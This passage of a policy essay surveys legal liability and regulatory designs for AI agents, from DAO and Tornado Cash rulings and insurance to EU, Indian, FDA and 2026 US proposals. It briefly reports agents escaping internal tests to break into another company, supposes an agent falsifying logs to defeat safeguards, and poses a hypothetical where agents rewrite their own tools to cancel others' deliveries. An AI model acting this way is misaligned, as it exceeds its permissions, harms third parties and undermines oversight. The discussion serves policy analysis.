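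The commission sued Ooki DAO for offering trades with borrowed money without registering. It delivered the court papers through the help chat on the organisation's website and a post in its online forum. In June 2023, a federal court in California ruled that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association that could be liable as a "person" under the law. The court ordered a penalty of $643,542, a trading ban and the closure of the website.

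Ooki DAO never appeared in court, so the commission won by default, and no one fully argued the other side. The judgment was against the organisation rather than each token holder. Another California court went further in March 2023 by letting people who lost money in a hack of the same project sue token holders as business partners. In a general partnership, one partner can owe the whole debt. This gives victims someone to sue, but it could be harsh on someone who bought a few tokens and never voted.

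*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned Tornado Cash, a payment-mixing program whose developers had given up their keys to some of its contracts. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers and others had used it to launder money. Six users sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them because the sanctions law applies to property, and nobody can own contracts that no one can change, control or stop others from using. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

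The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to. In the Ooki DAO case, people still voted on how to run the program, and the court treated them as an organisation. The judges in *Van Loon* considered only contracts that nobody could control, under a single sanctions law. They did not rule that the people who write such contracts are free of responsibility. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted the Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on two more serious charges.

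Prosecuting a developer or fining an organisation doesn't stop a program that no one controls, and a victim may recover nothing if the responsible people are anonymous or poor. Regulators have to act early, while identifiable developers still hold the keys that control the software, or focus on the exchanges and websites through which most people use it.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

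Strict liability makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was careless. The product rules are a limited form of this, because the victim still has to show a defect. A stricter rule would make whoever operates an agent pay for any damage it causes. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed such a rule for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million, but it never became law.

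The main advantage of strict liability is that the victim doesn't have to reconstruct how the agent reached its decision. It also encourages a company to use fewer agents when it can't make them safe. The drawback is that companies may avoid useful software because they would have to pay even for accidents nobody could have prevented. But without strict liability, the victim pays for those accidents instead, and the victim is even less able to prevent accidents than the company.

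A more serious problem is that the company may not have the money. If a firm with €1 million in assets causes €50 million of harm, it can pay for at most 2% of the harm, so the threat of liability does little to make it more careful. Compulsory insurance deals with this, as it does for cars. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to find the faulty component. The insurer may limit cover for a policyholder who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

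Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €1 million. It expects to pay €10 million a year, and a reserve of €20 million would be enough in more than 99% of years. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and every loss comes from a single fault that hits them all at once, the average loss is still €10 million a year. But the insurer owes nothing in most years and €1 billion in one year out of 100, when its reserve covers 2% of the claims.

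The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by an AI provider's mistake. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

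These reports show that insurers want to be able to exclude AI, but not how many policies do. Some insurers also sell special cover for AI failures. Still, a government that made insurance compulsory before enough insurers were willing to sell it would in effect ban the activity. It could instead require insurance up to an affordable amount and have the industry or the state cover larger losses, as many countries do for nuclear accidents. The European Union directive doesn't allow member states to cap a manufacturer's liability to victims, so in product cases such a scheme could limit only what the insurer pays.

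### A named responsible person

Insurance pays for harm, but victims and regulators also need to know whom to contact. A law could require every agent that makes payments or controls equipment to have a registered company or person who accepts legal responsibility for it. EU product rules already do something similar. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

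The named party must be able to change or stop the software, or have contracts with those who can. Otherwise, a company could appoint a poorly paid employee or an empty subsidiary as the responsible party. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with part of this problem inside companies. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how it is managed, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code concerns responsibility for managing systemic risks, so it doesn't decide who compensates a victim.

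A combination of these measures seems best for agents that can cause serious harm. The named company would carry insurance up to a set amount, pay victims without requiring them to prove fault, and then recover money from the model's provider or anyone else who contributed to the harm. The ordinary rules are enough for low-risk agents, such as one that sorts holiday photographs. No version works well for an anonymous copy of an open-weight model on a private computer, because nobody will register it.

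### The overseer who takes the blame

Naming an individual can also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but an operator who takes the blame protects the company and its technology. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators working with confusing instruments took much of the blame.

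A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 involved both a design flaw and an inattentive safety driver. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. American accident investigators found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

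Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road, so she bore some of the blame. But the investigators also criticised Uber for weak risk assessment and for failing to guard against drivers losing concentration, which people predictably do when a machine works well for hours. The criminal case dealt with her mistake but not the conditions that made it likely.

Overseers of software agents may have even less chance to prevent a failure. An employee who must approve 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day has 14.4 seconds for each. If one of those actions empties a bank account, the log will show that the employee approved it. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time for each decision.

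A fairer rule would hold an overseer responsible only for failures they had the time, information and authority to prevent. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close to this. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, though they must take over if the car signals them to with enough notice. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for keeping the car safe enough to drive itself.

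## How regulators could be organised for changing software

Courts usually deal with harm after it has happened. A regulator can act earlier, but with less evidence. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980, and it became known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) quotes his summary of the problem while a technology is new: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what harm the technology does, businesses and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

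Software's ability to change makes it easier to control but makes its effects harder to know. A browser company can fix a problem on nearly every copy overnight, so control doesn't have to be difficult even when the problem is discovered late. But an agent that acquires new tools every month is partly a new technology each time, so regulators may never reach a point where anyone knows its effects. Published model weights are the worst case, because nobody can recall them and people know few of their effects when they are published.

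### Fixed risk classes

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, which treats people worse because of a rating of their general behaviour. It classes others, including recruitment, credit and border control, as high-risk and requires a conformity assessment before sale. It has few special requirements for most other systems. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, noted that the proposed Act let most providers of high-risk systems certify their own compliance, and the final law does too.

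This approach works best for a product with one stable use. A company that plans to sell software for ranking job applicants can look up its duties before writing any code, and the authorities can concentrate on a limited list of products. If a later change counts as a substantial modification, the provider has to assess the product again.

General-purpose agents fit the Act's risk classes badly because the same agent can sort holiday photographs one day and job applicants the next. Kolt also criticised the procedure for updating the list of high-risk uses as cumbersome and brittle. However, the Commission must review the list every year, and it can add uses without a new law, although Parliament and the member states may object. That is quick enough for a new kind of product, but not for a customer who gives an existing agent a new task. For such cases, the Act provides that a deployer who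 turns a system to a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. This rule works only if deployers know about it.

The classes have also been slow to take effect since the Commission proposed them in 2021. The latest delay happened because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the newsletter AI Central.

### India's complex adaptive system framework

Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani argue in *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that risk classes can't work for AI at all. India's Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister published the paper but does not endorse it.

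A complex adaptive system consists of parts that react to one another and change as they do so, such as an ant colony, a city or a stock market. A small change can have very large effects, so studying the parts separately doesn't reveal what the whole will do. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop trying to predict outcomes and should instead follow five principles:

- Set limits on what AI systems may do, and build partitions between systems, like firebreaks in a forest.
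- Let people override a system, and require several people to approve high-risk actions.
- Make AI transparent through open licences for core algorithms, factsheets about training and known limitations, and regular audits.
- Decide in advance who is liable for failures, and require standard incident reports.
- Create a specialist regulator that can act quickly. It would monitor systems in real time and keep a national register of algorithms, perhaps with a second register of unexpected events.

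The framework is modelled on financial regulation. Nobody can predict a stock market, but regulators manage it with audited accounts, limits on borrowing, personal liability for executives and circuit breakers. The framework's main strength is that its partitions and limits still apply after an agent rewrites itself, so the regulator doesn't have to approve each version.

The comparison with markets has weaknesses. An exchange can halt trading based on a price, a single number that everyone can see, and it knows which firms are trading. AI agents have no equivalent number, and many of their operators are unknown. Sanyal and colleagues accept that self-improving software has no parallel in finance. They also describe market regulation as proven over decades of turmoil, which is hard to reconcile with the 2008 financial crisis.

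### Does complexity make risk classes impossible?

Sanyal and colleagues show that a risk classification can go out of date. A system that is low-risk today may become high-risk when its users, surroundings or abilities change. That is a good reason to repeat the classification, but it doesn't mean that risks are impossible to classify.

The paper asserts its stronger claim without demonstrating it. It compares the laws of several countries and explains why AI resembles other complex systems, but presents no case in which complexity made a risk classification fail. In its hypothetical example of a cascade, an algorithm that designs a facial recognition system evolves unexpectedly and so changes the result. The paper also acknowledges that some high risks, such as nuclear weapons, are obvious.

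Sorting software by risk takes less knowledge than predicting its behaviour. A regulator can treat an agent that controls a power station as more dangerous than one that sorts photographs without predicting what either will do. Similarly, a town can mark the land that floods and refuse to build a hospital there, even though nobody can forecast the weather three months ahead. Financial regulators also rely on risk classes, and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, require larger deposits for contracts whose prices swing more.

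Several of the paper's own remedies need the judgements it rejects.

| Remedy | What someone must judge in advance |
|---|---|
| Partitions between all systems | Nothing about risk, as long as there are no exceptions |
| Technical limits on behaviour | Which level of behaviour comes before harm |
| Several people's approval for high-risk actions | Which actions are high-risk |
| Overrides at key points | Where a person could still prevent the harm |
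| Sorting sectors and apps by risk level | The risk classes themselves |
| Incident reports and liability | Very little, because they respond to events |

The paper calls its approach "agnostic to risk assessment", but its discussion of accountability recommends sorting apps by risk level. Even the partitions need exceptions in practice. A hospital can't keep its laboratory results separate from its patient records, so someone has to decide which of the possible connections between systems (45 for ten systems) are safe enough to open.

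The framework therefore works better as an addition to risk classes than as a replacement for them. Partitions, incident reports and liability are useful when nobody can foresee a failure, and risk classes help a regulator decide where to build the strongest partitions.

### Scheduled reviews and sandboxes

A rule can include its own timetable for revision. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality limits every five years. Researchers call this approach planned adaptive regulation. The regulator says in advance when it will review a rule, what evidence it will collect in the meantime and what would make it change the rule.

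A regulator might let a company run purchasing agents for six months, with each agent limited to spending $200 a day. If wrongful payments stay below 0.1% of spending, the limit rises to $400. If they exceed 0.5%, it falls to $50. The company knows these terms from the start and can plan for them, and the regulator doesn't need to know the error rate when it writes the rule. This is a formal version of Renn's small, reversible steps.

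Regulators can collect such evidence through a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries its product for a limited time under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016, and the AI Act requires every EU country to set one up or join another's. Sanyal and colleagues also recommend sandboxes.

Scheduled reviews can easily be too slow. If software changes every month, a five-year review interval spans 60 versions. Regulators can miss their deadlines too, as the Environmental Protection Agency often has. Sandbox results may also mislead. A test of 20 agents supervised by careful engineers doesn't show what 20,000 will do, and the version tested may no longer exist.

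Regulators can tie reviews to events as well as dates. A new tool, a tenfold increase in the number of instances or an unexplained alarm could each start a review. Regulators can also test their own rules. In an example from Kolt, officials unhappy with existing incident reports offer rewards to people who find faults in high-risk systems. They randomly assign different rewards to different groups to learn which works best, then plant faults to see whether anyone finds them. Few regulators run such tests, but they would learn much more about whether a rule works than they would from a public consultation.

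### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark see two failures in current regulation. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and the industry bodies that have the knowledge don't answer to voters. They propose a regulatory market to separate the two jobs:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve this result.
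3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the result, and the government supervises them.

A private regulator of banks might require automatic access to samples of their transactions and use its own AI to check them. When a bank's software changes, the regulator could keep checking the results without approving each version. It could also hold licences in many countries, which would suit software that runs across borders.

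Companies that can choose their regulator may pick the most lenient one. Before 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad ones. The government can respond by withdrawing licences from regulators whose clients cause too much harm. This threat works when harms are frequent and measurable. A bank, for example, handles so many transactions that a high fraud rate shows up within days.

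Judging private regulators by their clients' accident records hardly works for rare disasters. If the government wants fewer than one serious accident per 100 company-years, a private regulator needs about 300 company-years without an accident to demonstrate this with 95% confidence, by the failure-free formula. With ten clients, that takes 30 years, during which a lenient regulator and a strict one could have identical records. Hadfield and Clark don't expect regulatory markets to work everywhere. When they published the proposal, Hadfield had a post at OpenAI and Clark worked at Anthropic, both of which would be customers in such a market.

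The idea reached Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes it as a bipartisan effort covering transparency, audits and the replacement of state laws. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to hire licensed "independent verification organisations". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compared their work to crash tests, with the government deciding how much risk is acceptable.

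There is no agreed test for severe AI risks comparable to a car's crash test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this objection to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, whose main requirements depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. Hadfield and Clark would probably answer that private regulators need paying customers before they will invest in such methods. That is plausible, but until the methods exist, a verifier's approval is mostly expert opinion.

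### Preparing for rare, large harms

Kolt borrows from public health, finance and climate policy, where officials prepare for disasters they can't forecast. He recommends that AI regulation try to anticipate large-scale harm, use a variety of safeguards that don't fail together, and keep working as AI spreads. He also recommends that regulators experiment with new methods and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

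Safeguards need to vary because they can share a weakness, as separately written versions of a program can. If three safeguards all rely on the same log, an agent that falsifies it may defeat all three. Kolt would therefore spread regulation across chip makers, cloud companies, developers and users. He also favours several regulators over one, and specifically recommends Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets.

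His advice on worst cases follows the maximin principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein summarises as "choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome". Suppose a country can permit unrestricted agents or require limits on them. With unrestricted agents, it gains €100 million in a normal year and loses €10 billion in a disastrous one. With limits, it gains €60 million in a normal year and loses €200 million at worst. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the limits only if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 250, and that chance may be unknown. A regulator following the maximin principle can choose the limits without knowing it, because their worst loss is smaller.

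Applied strictly, this principle could justify banning almost anything, because people can always imagine a worse disaster. Over-regulation also has a worst case, such as a treatment that arrives ten years late. Kolt accepts both points. He follows Sunstein in limiting the principle to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities, and he rejects the stricter rule of putting safety above everything else. Someone must still decide which disasters are realistic enough to count.

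Kolt would deal with changing systems mainly by keeping regulators informed. Regulators would run their own tests of new models' abilities, require developers to disclose their internal audits, and protect and perhaps pay employees who report dangers. He doubts that human overseers can keep up with fast or widespread systems, so he wants governments to invest in automated audits. These priorities are sensible, but they don't specify which changes in a system should make a regulator act.

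### Approving the developer: the FDA's pilot

A regulator can judge whether a company is careful enough to change its software on its own, rather than approve each product. The FDA tried this for medical software in a "pre-certification" pilot that began in 2017. An FDA official told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the agency wanted to replace occasional checks with continuous ones and learn more about the organisation behind each product.

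FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes a plan in which the agency would first appraise a company's culture and working methods, using measurements the company already kept. A company that did well would get a shorter review for new products and would then have to monitor how they performed in real use. This could avoid much repeated paperwork for software that changes every few weeks.

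The pilot ran into legal problems almost everywhere:

- The FDA enrolled only nine companies. Under a federal law on paperwork, an agency needs approval from another office before it puts the same questions to ten or more.
- It limited the pilot's formal use to a legal route for new types of device, so few products qualified.
- When the agency authorises a new type of device by this route, its conditions also apply to later devices of the same type. Conditions written for a trusted company would have covered competitors that nobody had appraised.
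- The FDA couldn't require participants to supply anything beyond what the law already demanded. They volunteered a lot of information, but in forms that were hard to compare.

The agency also repeated some old reviews, replacing some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company was certified or a full report, but a medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered.

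In September 2022, the FDA ended the pilot and concluded that the approach wasn't practical without new powers from Congress. The pilot produced little evidence on whether trusted companies make safer software, because the agency could never compare enough products. Steve Silverman, who formerly ran device compliance at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* for reviving the pilot with more support from Congress.

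A larger objection is that good companies also make bad updates, as CrowdStrike did. The FDA's design partly answers this by keeping a short product review and adding monitoring after sale. But a company can change after approval, just as its software can. Pear Therapeutics, one of the nine participants, filed for bankruptcy seven months after the pilot ended. A company's certificate therefore needs an expiry date, and the regulator should review the company again after a takeover or large staff cuts.

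### Evaluators inside AI companies

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most powerful AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
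|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Discussion draft | Announced on 3 December | Revised version of a July bill |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations |
| Rule for release | Models must meet government standards | A model needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, describes the evaluators as "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The government could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in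 effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

In September, Senator Adam Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. He later announced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. Approval before release already happens informally. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, then got permission on 8 July for a broad launch. The worst of the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a GPT-5.6 model, began three days later. The break-in came from OpenAI's own tests, which the permission for public sales didn't cover. A licence for release can't prevent such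 an incident, but evaluators who examine internal use might.

The bills also differ in how they could handle a model that changes. An evaluator who works inside a company can see a retrained model before staff start using it. Under a licensing scheme, much depends on when an altered model counts as a new one. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the July version of that bill, which gave the regulator 180 days to define a substantial modification. A developer would have to publish a new report no later than the release of a substantially modified model. The largest developers would also keep a private verifier with access to their records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional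 order would expire after 45 days.

These powers are for catastrophic risks, which the July bill defined as risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If a drifting agent cost 100,000 companies $5,000 each, the total would be $500 million, half the property damage threshold.

Embedded evaluators may grow too close to the people they work beside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same problem with inspectors at nuclear plants, so it limits how long each one can stay at a site. Funding is a more immediate problem. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* supports mandatory vetting but points out that the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of only $15 million. Placing five evaluators at each of five companies, at $300,000 a year per evaluator, would use half of that budget, not counting computing costs.

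Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has told developers of the most powerful models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Model, system or company

These designs also differ on what a regulator should approve. A model is the easiest unit to identify, because its weights are a file and its training uses a measurable amount of computing. The July FRONTIER bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later substantial modifications. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then substantially modified with another 2 × 10²⁵ would therefore exceed that threshold.

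The same weights can be much more dangerous with a bank login than without one, and the amount of computing used in training doesn't reflect that. Training also becomes more efficient over time. If reaching the same ability took a third as much computing each year as the year before, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years. The July bill let the regulator raise the threshold, but its summary mentions no power to lower it.

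A system includes the model's tools, memory and permissions, so it is a better guide to what could go wrong than the model alone. But there are many systems, and customers can change them without telling the developer. A company is easier to find than its systems, and company-wide duties can cover internal models that never become products.

| What the regulator approves | What should reopen the approval | What it tends to miss |
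|---|---|---|
| Model | Retraining or edited weights | New tools, notes and permissions |
| System | A new tool, purpose or kind of access | Changes that nobody records |
| Company | Worse procedures, a takeover or a serious incident | A careful company's bad update, and changes made by customers |

The FRONTIER bill based its requirements on both the model and the company developing it. Any developer that trained a large enough model had basic reporting duties. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years also needed a yearly audit, and one with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion needed a permanent verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in the top group. Company size is a reasonable guide to who can afford the costs, but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because a small start-up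 could train an equally capable model without needing a verifier.

For agents, the system seems the best unit to regulate for most purposes. Models need separate oversight when their abilities would be dangerous in almost any system. Duties on companies are the best way to cover work done before there is a product.

### Does EU law reach tests inside a company?

The AI Act generally starts to apply when someone places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. Lawyers disagree about whether this exclusion covers agents that escape from an internal test and break into another company's systems.

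Those who think it does have the plainer reading of the text, because the company was testing the model and hadn't sold it. The article makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to collect data, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well.

Others point to Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the exclusion covered everything before sale, the word "development" would have little effect. The same concern about purpose arises in a dispute over reporting. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that providers of these models should have to report cybersecurity breaches, as the Commission's non-binding texts say, even though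 the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems. Reading the definition narrowly would leave the authorities knowing much less than the companies.

The argument from Article 55 is fairly strong for a model that a company later sells in the EU, but the exclusion probably takes precedence if the company never sells it. A company that uses its own unsold agent for ordinary work in the EU, rather than only testing it, has put it into service, so the exclusion no longer applies.

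Campaigners want to close the same gap in US law. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomed an earlier Senate testing bill but objected that it required no disclosure before training or internal use. In September, a coalition letter published by the campaign group ARI (2026) asked the Senate for independent checks before models are used, whether inside or outside a company. The EU could settle the question by listing a few duties that apply during tests, such as isolating dangerous models and notifying the owner of any system an agent enters.

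### One agent on three cloud services

Suppose a wholesaler operating in France and the United States runs 300 copies of an agent that books lorries, 100 on each of three cloud services. The copies can rewrite their tools and share them. One night, when lorries are scarce, a copy changes its booking tool so it can also cancel bookings made by other departments. By morning all 300 copies have the new tool, and they have cancelled 90 deliveries, some to hospitals. The model's weights haven't changed, and nobody has released an update.

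| Design | Would anyone check the new tool first? | What would happen afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| EU risk classes | Probably not, because booking lorries isn't a listed high-risk use | Ordinary contract and liability law would apply |
| Indian framework | Yes, if rewriting a tool counts as a high-risk action | Partitions could keep the tool on one cloud, and the wholesaler would report the incident |
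| Scheduled reviews and sandboxes | Only if a new tool triggers a review | The regulator could change the conditions for running the agents |
| Private regulators | Yes, if their automatic checks cover tools | They could compare records from all three clouds and penalise the wholesaler |
| Kolt's preparedness | Perhaps, through an automated audit | Separate safeguards, such as a limit on cancellations, could reduce the damage |
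| Approval of the developer | No, but the appraisal should have asked who approves new tools | Monitoring after sale might reveal the fault |
| US bills of 2026 | No, because the model is the same and the wholesaler didn't develop it | Under the SAFE AI Act, the model's developer might be liable to the hospitals |

If the copies cancelled deliveries at equal rates, partitions would have reduced the cancellations from 90 to about 30. A rule requiring approval for new tools could have prevented all of them, but only if someone had already decided that rewriting a tool is risky. A private regulator with access to the wholesaler's records would probably find the fault fastest, since each cloud company sees only a third of the copies.

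A regulator that wants to stop the agent must also decide which company to order to stop it. If it orders only one cloud company to act, 200 of the 300 copies keep running. An order to the wholesaler can stop all 300, but only if the regulator knows that the wholesaler runs them and if the wholesaler knows where they are.
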